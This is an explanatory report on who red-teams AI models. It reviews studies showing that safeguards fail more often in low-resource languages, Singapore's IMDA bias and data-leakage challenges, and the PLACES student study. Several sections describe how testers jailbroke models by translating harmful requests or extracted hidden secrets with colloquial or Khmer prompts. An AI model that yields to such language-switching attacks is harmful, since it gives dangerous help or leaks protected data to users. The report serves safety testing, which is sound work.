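# Recruiting Multilingual and Culturally Diverse Red-Teamers for AI Models

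## What AI red-teaming is and why its testers were mostly English speakers

Red-teaming an AI model means probing it for harmful or unsafe behaviour so that its developer can correct that behaviour. Red-teamers write the test prompts and report the failures. Some work for the developer, and others are contractors, students or volunteers. An organiser's pool is the set of people they can call on.

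The term "red-teaming" comes from the US military. In *Red-Teaming for Generative AI*, Feffer, Sinha and colleagues (2024) trace its formal use to the 1960s, when a "red team" modelled the behaviour of the Soviet Union and a "blue team" represented the United States. Computer security specialists adopted the idea of thinking like an adversary, and AI developers followed. In late 2023, a US presidential executive order on AI mentioned red-teaming eight times and told federal agencies to write guidelines for it. Feffer and colleagues pointed out that the order left many questions open, including who besides the developers should take part.

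### From a test prompt to a safeguard

*Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms* (Ganguli, Lovitt and colleagues, 2022) describes how red-teaming worked at Anthropic, the company that develops the Claude models. Each red-teamer wrote a short note on what they planned to try, then held an open-ended conversation with an AI assistant. The instructions suggested topics but left the choice to the red-teamer. At every turn the assistant produced two responses, and the red-teamer picked the more harmful one. After the conversation, which usually lasted one to four turns, the red-teamer rated their success from 0 to 4. The exercise produced 38,961 of these attempts, or "attacks".

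A red-teamer's own score is weak evidence that a model failed, so organisers also use annotators, who judge whether a reported response is harmful. Anthropic had three annotators review each of 1,000 attacks, and they often disagreed. The researchers measured agreement with Fleiss's kappa, where 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means no more than chance would produce. Agreement among the red-teamer and the three annotators was 0.32 on the five-point scale and 0.49 when the question was reduced to success or failure. Among the annotators alone, who all came from one freelance platform, it was no higher than 0.55. The researchers had also let each red-teamer decide what "harmful" meant, because they considered the concept too complex and subjective to define.

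The developer then uses the results to improve its safeguards, the training and filters meant to stop a model from giving harmful responses. Anthropic used the pairs of responses to train a separate model that scores any response for harmlessness. It used these scores to filter responses, keeping only the two that scored as least harmful out of 16 the assistant drafted. It also used them in reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains the assistant itself to give responses that score well. Among assistants trained with reinforcement learning, larger ones were harder to attack than smaller ones.

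Everything in this chain depends on who was in the pool, because the scoring model learned from their choices. If none of them raised a subject, or none of them saw what was wrong with a response, the model had little to learn from.

### The early pools

Anthropic's pool consisted of 324 crowdworkers in the United States, 307 recruited on Amazon's Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks, and 17 on the freelance platform Upwork. Only 115 completed a demographic survey, of whom 94 described themselves as white or Caucasian, ten as Black or African American, three as Asian and one as Hispanic, Latino or Spanish. Nearly two-thirds of respondents had a college or graduate degree, compared with about a third of the US population. The published results cover gender, sexual orientation, age, ethnicity, education and disability but not languages, so it is unknown how many of the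 workers could have tested the assistant in a language other than English.

About 50 workers produced about 80% of the attacks. Mechanical Turk workers earned $7.50 to $9.50 for each set of five conversations, which rewarded speed, and some of them repeated one formula with small changes. Other attacks required knowledge of weapons or chemistry that the researchers could not be sure the workers had. No attack tested the models' ability to write computer code, although the training data included code. Because Anthropic collected the data anonymously, Ganguli and colleagues could not examine whether a red-teamer's background affected the kinds of attack they tried or how well those attacks worked. Much of the later argument about recruitment concerns this question. The paper's first open question for other researchers was "Who should red team and why?"

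OpenAI recruited differently for GPT-4 but ended up with a similar bias. Its *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) describes a pool of more than 50 experts in fields such as cybersecurity, nuclear risk, law, education and healthcare, chosen for their earlier research or experience. OpenAI acknowledged that these experts typically had ties to English-speaking Western countries such as the United States, Canada and the United Kingdom, and that its selection had probably influenced how they interpreted particular risks and probed the model's politics and values.

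As far as the published accounts show, neither company set out to exclude speakers of other languages, but both recruited where it was easy. A US crowdwork platform supplies US workers, and people with a record in AI safety come from a field that works mostly in English. In *The State of Multilingual LLM Safety Research*, Yong, Ermis and colleagues (2025) reviewed nearly 300 publications from 2020 to 2024 on the safety of large language models (LLMs), the type of system behind ChatGPT. They found that the field centred on English and that the gap between English and other languages was growing. Testing had changed little by 2025, when *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* described most of it as limited to English, and most red-teamers employed by companies as having limited proficiency in linguistic, sociocultural and historical matters.

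### Low-resource languages and the findings of 2023

A low-resource language is one with little text available for training models, however many people speak it. Researchers often measure this by the language's share of Common Crawl, a large public collection of web pages. *Multilingual Jailbreak Challenges in Large Language Models* (Deng, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) classes a language as high-resource if its share is above 1%, medium-resource if it is between 0.1% and 1%, and low-resource if it is below 0.1%. ("Jailbreaking" means getting a model past its safeguards.) By this measure, Bengali is low-resource despite having about 230 million native speakers (Mustafa and Wu, 2026, *Evaluating Multilingual Safety Benchmarks for Low-Resource Languages in the Majority World*), while Vietnamese, with far fewer, is high-resource. The labels vary between studies, and some researchers class Bengali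 as medium-resource.

Mustafa and Wu distinguish three kinds of shortage a language can face: too little data, too few tests designed for the language, and too few research institutions and annotators. The last may matter most for recruitment, since an organiser who wants red-teamers in a country needs somebody there to find and support them.

Two studies from 2023 prompted calls for wider recruitment. In one of them, *Low-Resource Languages Jailbreak GPT-4* (Yong, Menghini and Bach, 2023), GPT-4 gave harmful help in 79% of test cases when the requests were in low-resource languages, compared with less than 1% in English. The 79% counts a case if the safeguards failed in at least one of four languages; the rates for individual languages ranged from 16% for Guarani to 53% for Zulu. The researchers urged developers to red-team in many more languages.

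Deng and colleagues built MultiJail, a test set of 315 harmful English prompts that native speakers translated into nine other languages. GPT-4 gave unsafe responses to 10.16% of the prompts in low-resource languages and 3.60% in high-resource ones. An older ChatGPT model had higher rates in both groups, with a similar ratio between them.

Both teams tested GPT-4 as it stood in June 2023. OpenAI has since replaced that model several times, so the percentages are now of historical interest, but the design of MultiJail still matters for the question of who should test. Deng and colleagues took 300 of the 315 prompts from Anthropic's 2022 data. Speakers of Bengali, Swahili and Javanese translated the prompts, but nearly all the ideas of what a harmful conversation might be about came from crowdworkers in the United States. Such a test set can measure whether safeguards that work in English also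 work in Swahili, but it can't reveal a harm that people recognise only with knowledge of a particular culture or history, unless an American crowdworker happened to think of it.

### Why English safety training may not carry over

A language model learns many languages during pre-training, when it processes huge amounts of text. Safety training comes later, and developers do most of it with English data, as Mustafa and Wu describe. A model can therefore finish training able to answer a dangerous question in Zulu, having seen few or no Zulu examples of refusing one.

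Some of the safety training done in English carries over to other languages, and researchers disagree about where the rest gets lost. In *Low-Resource Safety Failures Are Action Failures, Not Representation Failures*, Aziz, Hanif and Koto (2026) tested three small open models, whose internal activity outsiders can inspect, in 23 languages. On average, the models refused 87.9% of harmful requests in high-resource languages but only 43.9% in low-resource ones. A pattern of internal activity that marks a request as harmful in high-resource languages still separated harmful from harmless requests in low-resource languages, but it was weaker and often fell short of the level associated with refusal. If that is the whole problem, fixing it takes fairly little data. Aziz and colleagues recovered many of the missing refusals with 32 harmful and 32 harmless examples in each language.

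Balani and Panda (2026), in *Hard Negatives Reveal What Easy Negatives Hide*, think this kind of test is too easy because its harmless requests look nothing like its harmful ones, so a detector can tell them apart by surface wording. They tried harmless requests that resemble harmful ones, and scored an English-trained detector on a scale where 1 is perfect separation and 0.5 is guessing. The score fell from 1.000 to 0.993 in French and from 0.977 to 0.561 in Amharic. Bad machine translation may explain part of the Amharic drop, but it cannot explain all of it, because the score for Telugu fell about ten times as far as the score for Vietnamese with translations of similar quality. The study covers nine languages and two small models, which is too few to settle the cause.

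Phrasing also matters. *The Illusion of Cross-Lingual Safety in Low-Resource Languages* (2026) compares literal translations of harmful prompts with culturally local versions in four African languages. It reports that the refusal signal, which earlier work had taken to be universal, breaks down on the local versions. To fix this, a developer needs examples from people who know the local expressions, because translating more English prompts would miss them.

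### Four answers to the question of who should test

One way to recruit multilingual and culturally diverse testers is to have national institutes name experts. A local institute should know better than a foreign company who understands the country's languages and society. The main example is a challenge that Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA) organised. *Ask What Your Country Can Do For You* (2025) describes it as a test of multilingual and multicultural bias across nine countries and languages, and counts it among the largest public exercises of its kind.

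Others would recruit residents through local universities. *Going PLACES* (2026), a study of text-to-image systems, contracted four universities in India, Nigeria and Ghana to recruit up to 200 students each. It deliberately avoided India's major metropolitan areas and the capitals of Nigeria and Ghana. On this view, living where the model will be used matters more than expertise in AI or in a risk area.

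Companies tend to favour extending their own networks of specialists and contractors. *OpenAI's Approach to External Red Teaming for AI Models and Systems* (2025) lists geographic location and languages spoken among the things that may vary when a company assembles a team. Microsoft's *Enhancing AI security through global AI red teaming* says that many of the highest-risk failures require multilingual or regional knowledge that no single internal team can fully replicate. Microsoft addresses this through its External Red Team Alliance, which combines unrestricted gifts to 18 university labs on six continents with a network of outside specialists who take part directly in testing.

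The remaining answer is to automate most of the work, with language models writing the test prompts and software translating them. The obvious attraction is cost. Ganguli and colleagues had already called manual red-teaming by crowdworkers expensive and possibly slow at scale. Research has moved heavily in this direction. *On the Framing Effect of AI Red-Teaming Instructions* (Feffer, Qian and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 228 published red-teaming works, of which 190 describe automated methods and 38 describe manual exercises, though companies may divide their own testing differently. Feffer and colleagues also ran 22,500 automated attacks, varying only the instructions to the attacking model. The success rate changed with the length of the instructions, how precisely they named a risk, and whether they included examples. Somebody has to decide what goes into the instructions, and that choice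 also limits which harms an automated exercise can find.

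## The case for experts chosen by national institutes: the Singapore exercises

In the *Singapore AI Safety Red Teaming Challenge Evaluation Report* (2025), IMDA and its partner Humane Intelligence, a US nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, write that it is "not possible for any one party" to test models across all the world's languages and cultures. They want countries to agree on "a consistent methodology so that we can test as a global community." Each country's institute would then need to choose experts only in its own languages, and could rely on other countries' results for the rest.

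IMDA also thinks existing tests miss much of what matters in Asia. Popular bias tests hardly cover regional prejudices. Most tests in other languages check how well a model handles the language, and few check whether it repeats prejudices common among the language's speakers.

*Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products* (2025), by Microsoft's AI red team, lists as an open question how to extend red-teaming to other languages and cultures. Linguists and sociologists rarely seem to take part in red-teaming. None of the 22 people interviewed for *Red Teaming LLMs as Socio-Technical Practice* (2026) had worked with anyone outside computer science on red-teaming language models.

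### The argument for public red-teaming

In *Ask What Your Country Can Do For You*, Wm. Matthew Kennedy of the Oxford Internet Institute and colleagues, some from IMDA and Humane Intelligence, make a related argument about a "responsibility gap" in testing. Most people who can red-team at scale work for AI labs. Companies that build products on the labs' models may be unable or unwilling to run their own tests and may trust that the models are already safe. Public bodies have seldom seen testing as their job.

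Kennedy and colleagues also discuss two criticisms of current practice. Developers' in-house teams tend to use the developers' categories of harm and are often not diverse enough to find the problems users would find. The standard lists of AI risks are too general to apply directly to a place with its own norms. A public exercise would address both problems by drawing its red-teamers from a whole country or region. Kennedy and colleagues add that it would give civil society more say over how AI is used and help small companies meet obligations they otherwise could not.

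Their evidence comes from three exercises in late 2024. Humane Intelligence ran the first alongside a pilot by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology. Any US resident aged 18 or over could enrol, and 457 did. They tested three models in set scenarios, such as a meal planner that should not give harmful food advice. For the second exercise, held at a security conference, the organisers chose red-teamers from the 30 highest scorers. The third, Singapore's, was the only multilingual one.

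Singapore's in-person round recruited by invitation through institutions, almost the opposite of the open US exercise. The claim that such exercises draw on "the diversity of an entire national jurisdiction" fits open enrolment much better than it fits a delegation of six. Kennedy and colleagues also compare the three exercises only with one another, not with in-house red-teaming of the same models, so they cannot show that a public pool finds more than an in-house team.

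### How the 2024 exercise worked

IMDA worked with one partner institution in each of nine countries. Each partner identified suitable experts, and IMDA and Humane Intelligence supplied the method, training and testing platform. Most partners were universities or research bodies, but Thailand's was a government agency and South Korea's was NAVER, an internet company. AI Singapore, the partner for Singapore, had also developed one of the models being tested.

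| Country | Partner institution | Regional language | Main bias concerns, in the order reported |
|---|---|---|---|
| China | Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence | Mandarin | National identity, geography, gender |
| India | Indian Institute of Technology Madras | Hindi | Caste, religion, gender |
| Indonesia | Badan Riset dan Inovasi Nasional | Indonesian | Socio-economic status, geography, religion |
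| Japan | University of Tokyo | Japanese | Gender, socio-economic status, race and ethnicity |
| Malaysia | Universiti Sains Malaysia | Malay | Race and ethnicity, religion, socio-economic status |
| Singapore | AI Singapore | Malay | Race and ethnicity, religion, socio-economic status |
| South Korea | NAVER | Korean | Gender, geography, physical appearance |
| Thailand | Electronic Transactions Development Agency | Thai | National identity, socio-economic status, geography |
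| Vietnam | Hanoi University of Science and Technology | Vietnamese | Geography, gender, age |

Each delegation had five red-teamers and one annotator, according to the University of Tokyo's *Event Report* (2024), which two of the Japanese participants wrote. The 54 experts IMDA counts were therefore 45 red-teamers and nine annotators. IMDA describes them as experts in fields such as linguistics, sociology and cultural studies, and says most had no background in AI. The balance between AI and other backgrounds differed between delegations, though. Japan's six members came from two universities, the Japan AI Safety Institute, the Japan Deep Learning Association and a national research centre for large language models.

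The work began with online workshops on 22 and 23 October 2024 to choose which harms to test for. The organisers started from the Bias Benchmark for Question Answering, a set of questions about social biases in the English-speaking United States. They asked each red-teamer to bring at least ten examples of bias, in English and in the regional language, under headings such as gender, religion and disability. The participants then voted on which categories mattered most in their own countries.

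Some of their answers did not fit the organisers' headings. India's team asked for caste, and South Korea's for physical appearance. Vietnam's team chose age, but described prejudice against the young rather than the old, because older people there enjoy more respect. Even familiar headings covered different things in different countries. South Korean participants explained that people link both region and gender to political views, so a remark about somebody's home province can also imply how they vote. A foreign tester relying on a dictionary would probably not have known to look for that link.

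IMDA reduced the results to five categories for testing: gender; geography and national identity; race, religion and ethnicity; socio-economic status; and an open category for concerns particular to one country.

Letting an institution choose the experts also gives it influence over which harms they raise. China's team put foreign stereotypes of Chinese people first and treated religion as a low priority. That may reflect what people in China worry about, but six people whom a single institution helped select are not enough to show whether it does. IMDA warned that such small groups may not represent the diversity within each country. India's team, for instance, tested only in Hindi.

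The delegations met in Singapore and spent 4 November in training. The next day, each tested for two hours in English and two hours in its regional language. Each country tested three of these four models: Anthropic's Claude 3.5, Meta's Llama 3.1, Cohere's Aya 23 and AI Singapore's SEA-LION. IMDA assigned the models according to the languages each was known to support and used codenames to hide their identities. Red-teamers flagged responses they thought were biased and gave a reason for each.

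IMDA wanted to know what bias people would meet in normal use, so it told the red-teamers to make everyday requests, as ordinary users would, and not to use hacking methods. Annotators were to award points only if the conversation could happen naturally and the prompt included names, holidays or other references showing that its writer came from the region.

One accepted response shows why local knowledge mattered. A model wrote a conversation between three Singaporean prisoners and gave the gambler a Chinese name, the drunk an Indian name and the drug user a Malay name. No single line is offensive, so a reader who doesn't know which vices Singaporeans associate with which ethnic group would miss the harm. At the workshop, Singapore's team had listed the stereotype of Indians as alcoholics.

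Models sometimes did better than expected. One gave detailed, respectful information about the funeral rites of an indigenous group in Sulawesi, Indonesia. Overall, though, IMDA found more failures than successes.

A biased response earned three points if the red-teamer got it with one prompt, two points with two prompts and one point with three. Longer conversations earned nothing. Teams could also win bonus points for covering four of the five categories, finding many failures within one category, and variety. IMDA favoured short conversations because it planned to build automated tests from the data, and single prompts are easier to reuse.

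This choice affected the results. Of the accepted responses, 86.1% followed a single prompt, which IMDA presents as a sign of how easily bias appears in everyday use. That may be true, but the scoring also gave red-teamers a strong reason to stop after one prompt and try something new. They earned no points for finding biases that emerge slowly in a long conversation, so the exercise could reveal little about them.

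### What the 2024 numbers measure

In the English round, the red-teamers flagged 829 responses. Annotators accepted 408 of them as biased (49.2%), rejected 408 and left 13 in dispute. In the regional-language round, annotators accepted 927 of 1,380 (67.2%). IMDA concluded that safeguards against cultural bias may work less well outside English, and that models did significantly worse in the regional languages than in English, except in Mandarin and Hindi. It described the findings as "indicative signals" because of the experiment's limits.

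A gap of 18 percentage points on more than 2,000 responses is unlikely to be due to sampling error, but weaker safeguards are only one of several possible causes.

The main difficulty is that both percentages are shares of flagged responses. Red-teamers flagged a response only after deciding that it was biased, so the 67.2% measures how often annotators agreed with them. A model that failed once in a thousand conversations would score 100% if the red-teamer flagged only that failure. A harmful response rate is the share of all test conversations in which a model gave a response judged harmful. Calculating it also requires the number of conversations with no flagged responses, which IMDA's published tables don't include.

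Press coverage missed this distinction. Chia (2025) reported in the Straits Times article *Landmark Singapore study flags racial, cultural, gender biases in AI models* that more than half of 5,313 answers from the models were biased, including two out of three in regional languages. The 5,313 are the flagged responses from the in-person and online rounds combined, not everything the models wrote.

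Campaign Asia read too much into another figure in its headline, *Nearly 70% of bias incidents in AI LLMs occur in regional languages*. Regional languages accounted for 69.4% of the accepted responses, but they also accounted for 62% of the flagged responses, so they would have supplied most of the accepted responses even if annotators had accepted the same share in both rounds.

The prompts also differed, because red-teamers wrote their own and no common set went to every model in every language. The instructions for the second round suggested typing the same prompt in English and the regional language side by side, which could have produced a fair comparison, but the published totals mix paired and unpaired prompts. Red-teamers also started the regional round with two hours of practice from the English round, and the instructions allowed them to reuse their prompts from it.

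IMDA acknowledges that fluency may have widened the gap further. People generally find it easier to write a natural request full of local references in the language they use every day. A higher success rate in Thai might partly mean that Thai experts are better at testing in Thai.

The scorers also differed, with IMDA-affiliated staff judging the English responses and each country's own annotator judging those in its regional language. A stricter standard in Singapore would lower the English figure and leave the regional one unchanged. The country annotators belonged to the delegations whose work they judged, and those delegations were competing for prizes. Nothing suggests that any annotator favoured their own team, and IMDA and Humane Intelligence had the final say on disputes. Still, the arrangement could have raised acceptance in the regional-language round only.

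The breakdown by category fits this explanation, though it doesn't prove it. The gap between English and regional languages was smallest for race, religion and ethnicity, where annotators accepted 55.6% of flagged responses in English and 63.8% in regional languages. It was largest in the open category of country-specific concerns, where they accepted 44.3% in English and 77.3% in regional languages. An official in Singapore would be least likely to recognise these biases in a response about, say, Vietnam or India. But the models may also have handled these subjects worse in regional languages. The category is also small, with 79 flagged responses in English and 119 in regional languages. IMDA could have separated the two explanations by having the same people judge both sets.

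According to the University of Tokyo's account of the closing session, the teams from Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore and India said they had found it easier to get harmful responses in English, while the other five had found it easier in their own languages. IMDA's *Stress-testing AI* (2025), an early summary of the exercise, also mentions that English was easier for some countries. Yet the evaluation report places Indonesia, Malaysia and Singapore among the countries with relatively high success rates in the regional round. These findings can both be true, because how hard a red-teamer had to work for a failure is different from how often an annotator agreed that it was one.

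Poor language ability made safety harder to judge. Models sometimes replied in the wrong language or mixed several in one response. Thailand's team called some models useless because they were slow and produced gibberish. Such a model may avoid giving a biased response only because it cannot give a coherent one, so the lack of bias does not show that its safeguards work.

The 2024 exercise is mainly evidence that people from these countries could find more than a thousand biased responses in a few hours, many on subjects that American tests leave out. The results do not mean that the models were equally safe in all languages. Translated tests such as MultiJail are better suited to measuring differences in safety between languages.

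### The online round

From 9 to 20 December 2024, 308 people from seven of the countries tested the models online in their own time. This round added Tamil to the list of languages. Participants flagged 3,104 responses, of which annotators accepted 1,887. Much less is known about what this larger group found because IMDA based its detailed analysis on the in-person round.

In a rough comparison of the totals, annotators accepted 60.8% of the responses flagged online and 60.4% of those flagged in person. The in-person experts each produced about 30 accepted responses in four hours, against about six per person online over 12 days, but they had travelled to Singapore for a competition, while the online group could log in for ten minutes and leave. If the experts were much better at spotting harmful responses, one might expect annotators to accept a larger share of their flags, but the two rates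 were nearly the same. The overall rates could still hide differences in the mix of languages or in the kinds of harm each group found.

Some of the experts doubted that they were the right people for the job. The University of Tokyo reports that red-teamers shared the impression that future exercises should invite students and volunteers from many disciplines, who would have more time to write careful prompts and analyse the conversations.

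### Why annotation was the hardest part

IMDA called annotation the hardest part of the project. It had to find people who knew both the language and the culture, train them and check their work. A half-day of training covered the scoring rules and some difficult cases. During the event, annotators worked at a separate venue and struggled to finish in time. They found regional-language responses harder to assess than English ones, and IMDA concluded that several annotators for each language would have helped.

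Having only one annotator per country was a serious weakness, because nobody can calculate how much another qualified person from the same country would have differed. In 2022 Anthropic had used three annotators, which let it measure how often they disagreed. IMDA found that acceptance rates varied widely between countries and languages, and took this as a sign that red-teamers and annotators had brought their own ideas of what counts as bias.

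Annotators had to choose between "harmful" and "not harmful", and some would have preferred a sliding scale. IMDA gives several examples of responses that were difficult to place:

- A man from Bihar, a state in India, was looking for a partner, and the model suggested cities in Bihar. A red-teamer flagged this as excluding other regions, but many people in India do look for a partner from a similar background.
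- A model said that one of two professions paid better. This could be a prejudice about status or simply a fact about salaries.
- A model assigned sports to Singaporean pupils according to the ethnic group their names suggested.
- Some prompts pushed the model to say which of two groups was more likely to commit crimes. The model named one, but it may only have been repeating whichever group came first. Nobody had tried the same prompts with the order reversed.

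The last of these is a flaw in the test that better instructions could fix. The others are disagreements about what a fair response would be, so the result depends on whose judgement prevails. IMDA recommended that future organisers work out the cost and time of annotation at the start and write clearer guidance on borderline cases.

These difficulties limit how far countries can rely on each other's results. Annotators in Hanoi and Tokyo can follow the same scoring procedure but have different thresholds for calling a response harmful. IMDA did not want a single threshold, and advised organisers to set the threshold according to each society's expectations. Another country can therefore use a result from Vietnam as evidence of what people there find harmful in a model, but a higher percentage for Vietnamese than for Japanese doesn't show that the model is worse in Vietnamese.

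### The 2026 exercise

IMDA held a second exercise from 19 to 21 January 2026, this time with Terra Systems, a technology and cybersecurity company. Brunei, Cambodia, Laos, Myanmar and the Philippines joined the original nine countries, adding Khmer, Lao, Burmese and Filipino to the exercise's languages. IMDA's *Challenge Report* (2026) describes the recruitment rule more precisely than the earlier report did. Each partner institution nominated five red-teamers proficient in English and the country's regional language.

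The reported numbers of people differ. Five nominees from each of 14 institutions would make 70, and the acknowledgements name 68 red-teamers, but IMDA says more than 80 took part. IMDA's *Singapore AI Safety Red Teaming Challenge* (2026), an earlier leaflet, refers to over 80 "participants", a term that may include people who did no testing.

The subject changed from bias to data leakage, which happens when an AI application reveals information that it should protect. The organisers built seven simulated applications and hid secret text, known as a flag, in each. Red-teamers had three hours, divided equally between English and the regional language, to get the applications to reveal the flags. Software produced the regional-language versions, and the partner institutions checked them. Each country worked with one of two models, AI Singapore's SEA-LION v4 or Google's Gemma 3. Recruitment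 changed with the subject, and the red-teamers now included specialists in AI and cybersecurity as well as linguists and sociologists.

This design avoided the worst problem of the 2024 exercise, which was deciding whether a response was harmful, because a red-teamer either submitted the correct flag or did not. The seven tasks were also the same in both languages, and IMDA calculated success per attempt instead of per flagged response.

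The drawback was that local knowledge mattered less. A leaked password is the same failure in any country, so the exercise could not reveal local harms. The red-teamers contributed their command of the language, and the exercise did produce evidence for recruiting native speakers. Singapore's team found that formal Malay translated directly from English exposed fewer leaks than colloquial Malay. Approaches that had worked in Vietnamese did not produce comparable results on applications in other regional languages. IMDA took this to mean that each language has its own weaknesses, which is the strongest support in either exercise for testing country by country.

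The comparison between English and regional languages was less one-sided than the publicity suggested. IMDA grouped the attempts into four types. Two types succeeded more often in regional languages than in English, at 52.54% against 21.59% and 58.90% against 48.15%. A third had almost equal success rates, at 47.25% in regional languages and 46.28% in English. The fourth, which relied on social and cultural conventions, succeeded more often in English, at 37.56% against 26.26%. The regional figures are averages across countries, without a breakdown by language, so a few very weak languages could account for much of the difference. GovInsider's *Tricking GenAI chatbot with sweet talk* (2026) nevertheless reported that the applications were "far more secure" in English.

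One red-teamer needed 58 attempts to extract the secret from an application in English, which took 1.09 hours according to the IMDA leaflet, but the Khmer version revealed it on the first attempt. Khmer is a low-resource language, and the result fits the pattern researchers found in 2023.

As a measurement, however, this example is limited to one person's experience with one application. IMDA's two accounts of it also differ. According to the full report, the red-teamer used the same simple question in both languages, but the leaflet describes the successful English attempt as a more elaborate argument. Chance could also have affected the result. In another of IMDA's examples, the same Khmer question produced a leak in one case but not in another, though the secret text was different. Darshini Ramiah, one of the organisers, told GovInsider that the team could not say for certain which features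 of the wording caused such differences.

Only six red-teamers completed all seven tasks in both languages, although everyone completed at least one in each. IMDA advised developers to tune and test an application separately in every language it supports, and to involve native speakers in both design and testing.

### Whether others have taken up the method

The Singapore exercises have gained some official recognition. Singapore AISI's *IMDA’s AI Safety Red Teaming Challenge* (2025) says that such initiatives support joint testing by national AI safety institutes. Representatives of an international AI measurement network and a working group of the Association of Southeast Asian Nations observed the 2026 event. The *Global Index on Responsible AI* (2026) cites the 2024 exercise as a good example of testing outside English.

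Repeats of the exercise are harder to find. IMDA continued partly to track whether models improved in each language over time, but it changed the type of harm, the models and the scoring in 2026, so that exercise cannot be used to measure improvement. The 2025 evaluation report named one follow-up elsewhere. IndiaAI, the Indian government's hub for national AI projects, was looking to run a similar exercise that would examine cultural bias in different parts of India and go beyond Hindi. There appears to be no public report that it took place.

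Indian institutions have also addressed this concern in other ways. TelecomLive's *Government tells IndiaAI developers to fix bias checks in AI models* reports that officials told developers backed by IndiaAI to prioritize reducing bias before release, with particular care over caste, gender, food, region and religion. Janki Atul Nawale, who was part of India's delegation in 2024, later led the work behind INDIC-BIAS, a fairness test covering 85 Indian identity groups. *FairI Tales*, by Nawale, Khan and colleagues, explains that the team consulted domain experts to choose more than 1,800 topics, then generated and checked 20,000 scenario templates.

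In August 2026, AI4Bharat, a group at the Indian Institute of Technology Madras, launched a platform called Voice of India with the company Josh Talks AI. According to Rediff's *Voice Of India Platform To Assess AI Systems For Indian Contexts* (2026), the platform assesses AI systems on Indian languages, accents and dialects, as well as safety and cultural appropriateness. The institute had been India's partner in both Singapore exercises.

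## The case for students and residents recruited by local universities: the PLACES study

Some of the experts at the 2024 Singapore exercise wanted future organisers to invite students. In PLACES, a project by researchers at Google DeepMind and several universities, more than 500 students at four universities in India, Nigeria and Ghana tested text-to-image models, which turn written descriptions into pictures.

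Supporters call this approach participatory because people who live with a society's norms help define harm, rather than only testing for harms that others have listed. They start from the idea that harm is partly a matter of convention. *Red Teaming LLMs as Socio-Technical Practice* cites earlier studies showing that definitions of risk reflect the values and priorities of whoever decides what to test. Quaye, Rastogi and colleagues (2025) point out in *From Seed to Harvest* that a small group may overlook a model's failures because nobody in it has the cultural background to recognise them.

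Recruiting abroad may not be enough if it reaches only AI specialists in the capital, whose education and work may resemble those of the existing testers. *Going PLACES* describes people in secondary cities as under-represented in AI safety, and its researchers considered this when choosing their locations. They also argue that open online challenges mostly collect failures that fit popular Western ideas of safety, unless organisers work with a community and let it define harms.

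PLACES recruited below the national level, whereas *Ask What Your Country Can Do For You* proposes national exercises. The PLACES researchers chose one city in northern India and one in the south because the two differ in language and culture.

### The open challenge that came first

PLACES took its method and testing website from Adversarial Nibbler, an online competition open to anyone (Quaye, Parrish and colleagues, 2024). Participants looked for prompts that seemed harmless but led a model to produce a harmful picture. They typed a prompt, saw up to 12 pictures from several models and selected any they considered harmful. They then answered four questions, including what kind of harm the picture contained and which group it targeted.

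The first round ran from July to October 2023. The organisers advertised it on the social network X and on Kaggle, a website for data science competitions, and held events at colleges including Harvard and Carnegie Mellon. Of the 214 people who tried at least one prompt, 88 submitted a harmful picture. The organisers estimated from website traffic, without asking participants where they lived, that 57.5% were in North America, 20.7% in Asia, 12.9% in Europe and 7.3% in Latin America. Eleven people in Africa looked at the information page, but none entered a prompt.

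One enthusiast tried 7,161 prompts and supplied about 37% of the round's 1,518 submissions. The median participant submitted three.

Five professional raters then reviewed each submission. Participants had labelled 407 submissions as stereotypes or bias, but at least three of the five raters chose that label for only three submissions. Quaye and colleagues suspected that the raters' backgrounds and experiences differed from the participants', and acknowledged that the raters were probably a much less diverse group. If so, recruiting more widely achieves little when the people who check the results can't recognise the stereotypes and bias that the new recruits report.

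The organisers aimed the second round at sub-Saharan Africa. *Adversarial Nibbler Challenge* (Aroyo and Smith-Loud, 2024) describes talks at developer conferences in Ghana and Nigeria, webinars and an event in Lagos. A student developer club at Academic City University College in Accra, Ghana, promoted the contest as "a prompt hacking competition". This time, 83 of the 111 participants came from 14 countries in the region.

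The organisers of an open challenge can therefore change the geographic mix of its testers within a few months if they make an effort to reach people. The effect on language was much smaller, with only 127 of 3,716 prompts (about 3%) using African languages. The organisers had recruited largely through technology events, some in the biggest cities, which PLACES set out to avoid.

### How the universities recruited and trained students

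Each university's contract provided for up to 200 students, all aged 18 or over, and up to 15 staff members as supervisors. Together they were to produce 5,000 prompts in 12 weeks. The table shows what each university delivered, with Adversarial Nibbler for comparison.

| Location | University | Submissions | Unique prompts | Identified submitters | Prompts with a cultural reference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
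| Cape Coast, Ghana | University of Cape Coast | 6,565 | 4,977 | 81 | 56% |
| Kano, Nigeria | Bayero University Kano | 5,152 | 4,805 | 183 | 71% |
| Mangalore, India | St Joseph Engineering College | 7,536 | 5,547 | 140 | 55% |
| Phagwara, India | Lovely Professional University | 6,886 | 5,286 | 120 | 50% |
| All of PLACES | | 26,139 | 20,553 | 524 | 58% |
| Adversarial Nibbler | Open to anybody online | 3,025 | 2,396 | 104 | 74% |

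The count of submitters in Mangalore may be too low because a processing error removed the submitter's identity from 58% of the records there.

In Nigeria and Ghana, the researchers chose universities where they already had contacts. Kano is one of Nigeria's largest cities, though not its capital. *Going PLACES* thanks Cape Coast staff including Stephen Moore, a mathematics lecturer who co-founded a group developing translation tools for Ghanaian languages. MyJoyOnline reported that Moore had received a $30,000 research grant from Google. Such contacts make it easier to start a project but favour universities that the company's researchers already know.

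The universities had some freedom in how they recruited. More than 300 students registered at SJEC, a college in Mangalore, according to its web page *Adversarial Nibbler Challenge*. The college chose 150 after reviewing their answers for interest and suitability, and divided them into ten groups of 15, each under a member of staff. Both Indian universities kept the same students throughout and set weekly quotas, while those in Nigeria and Ghana paid for each prompt.

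Training began with online workshops on generative AI and the harms it can cause. The researchers showed a harmful picture for each category on the form, but told students that the examples were narrow and that they were free to broaden the definitions. In one example from the Indian workshops, a request for an Indian man eating with his hands in the street had produced a picture of a malnourished man sitting in the middle of the road. For Nigeria and Ghana, the researchers changed "Indian" to "African" and the model made the same mistake.

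Students then attended events at the universities, where they practised writing prompts about local symbols and metaphors that a model might misunderstand. *Going PLACES* reports, as an insight from the workshops, that some participants in Nigeria objected to a picture of a cat's eye because people there associate cats with witchcraft. But Aroyo and Smith-Loud had described the same case in May 2024 as a finding from the second round of the open challenge, so it does not show that workshops are needed to find such harms.

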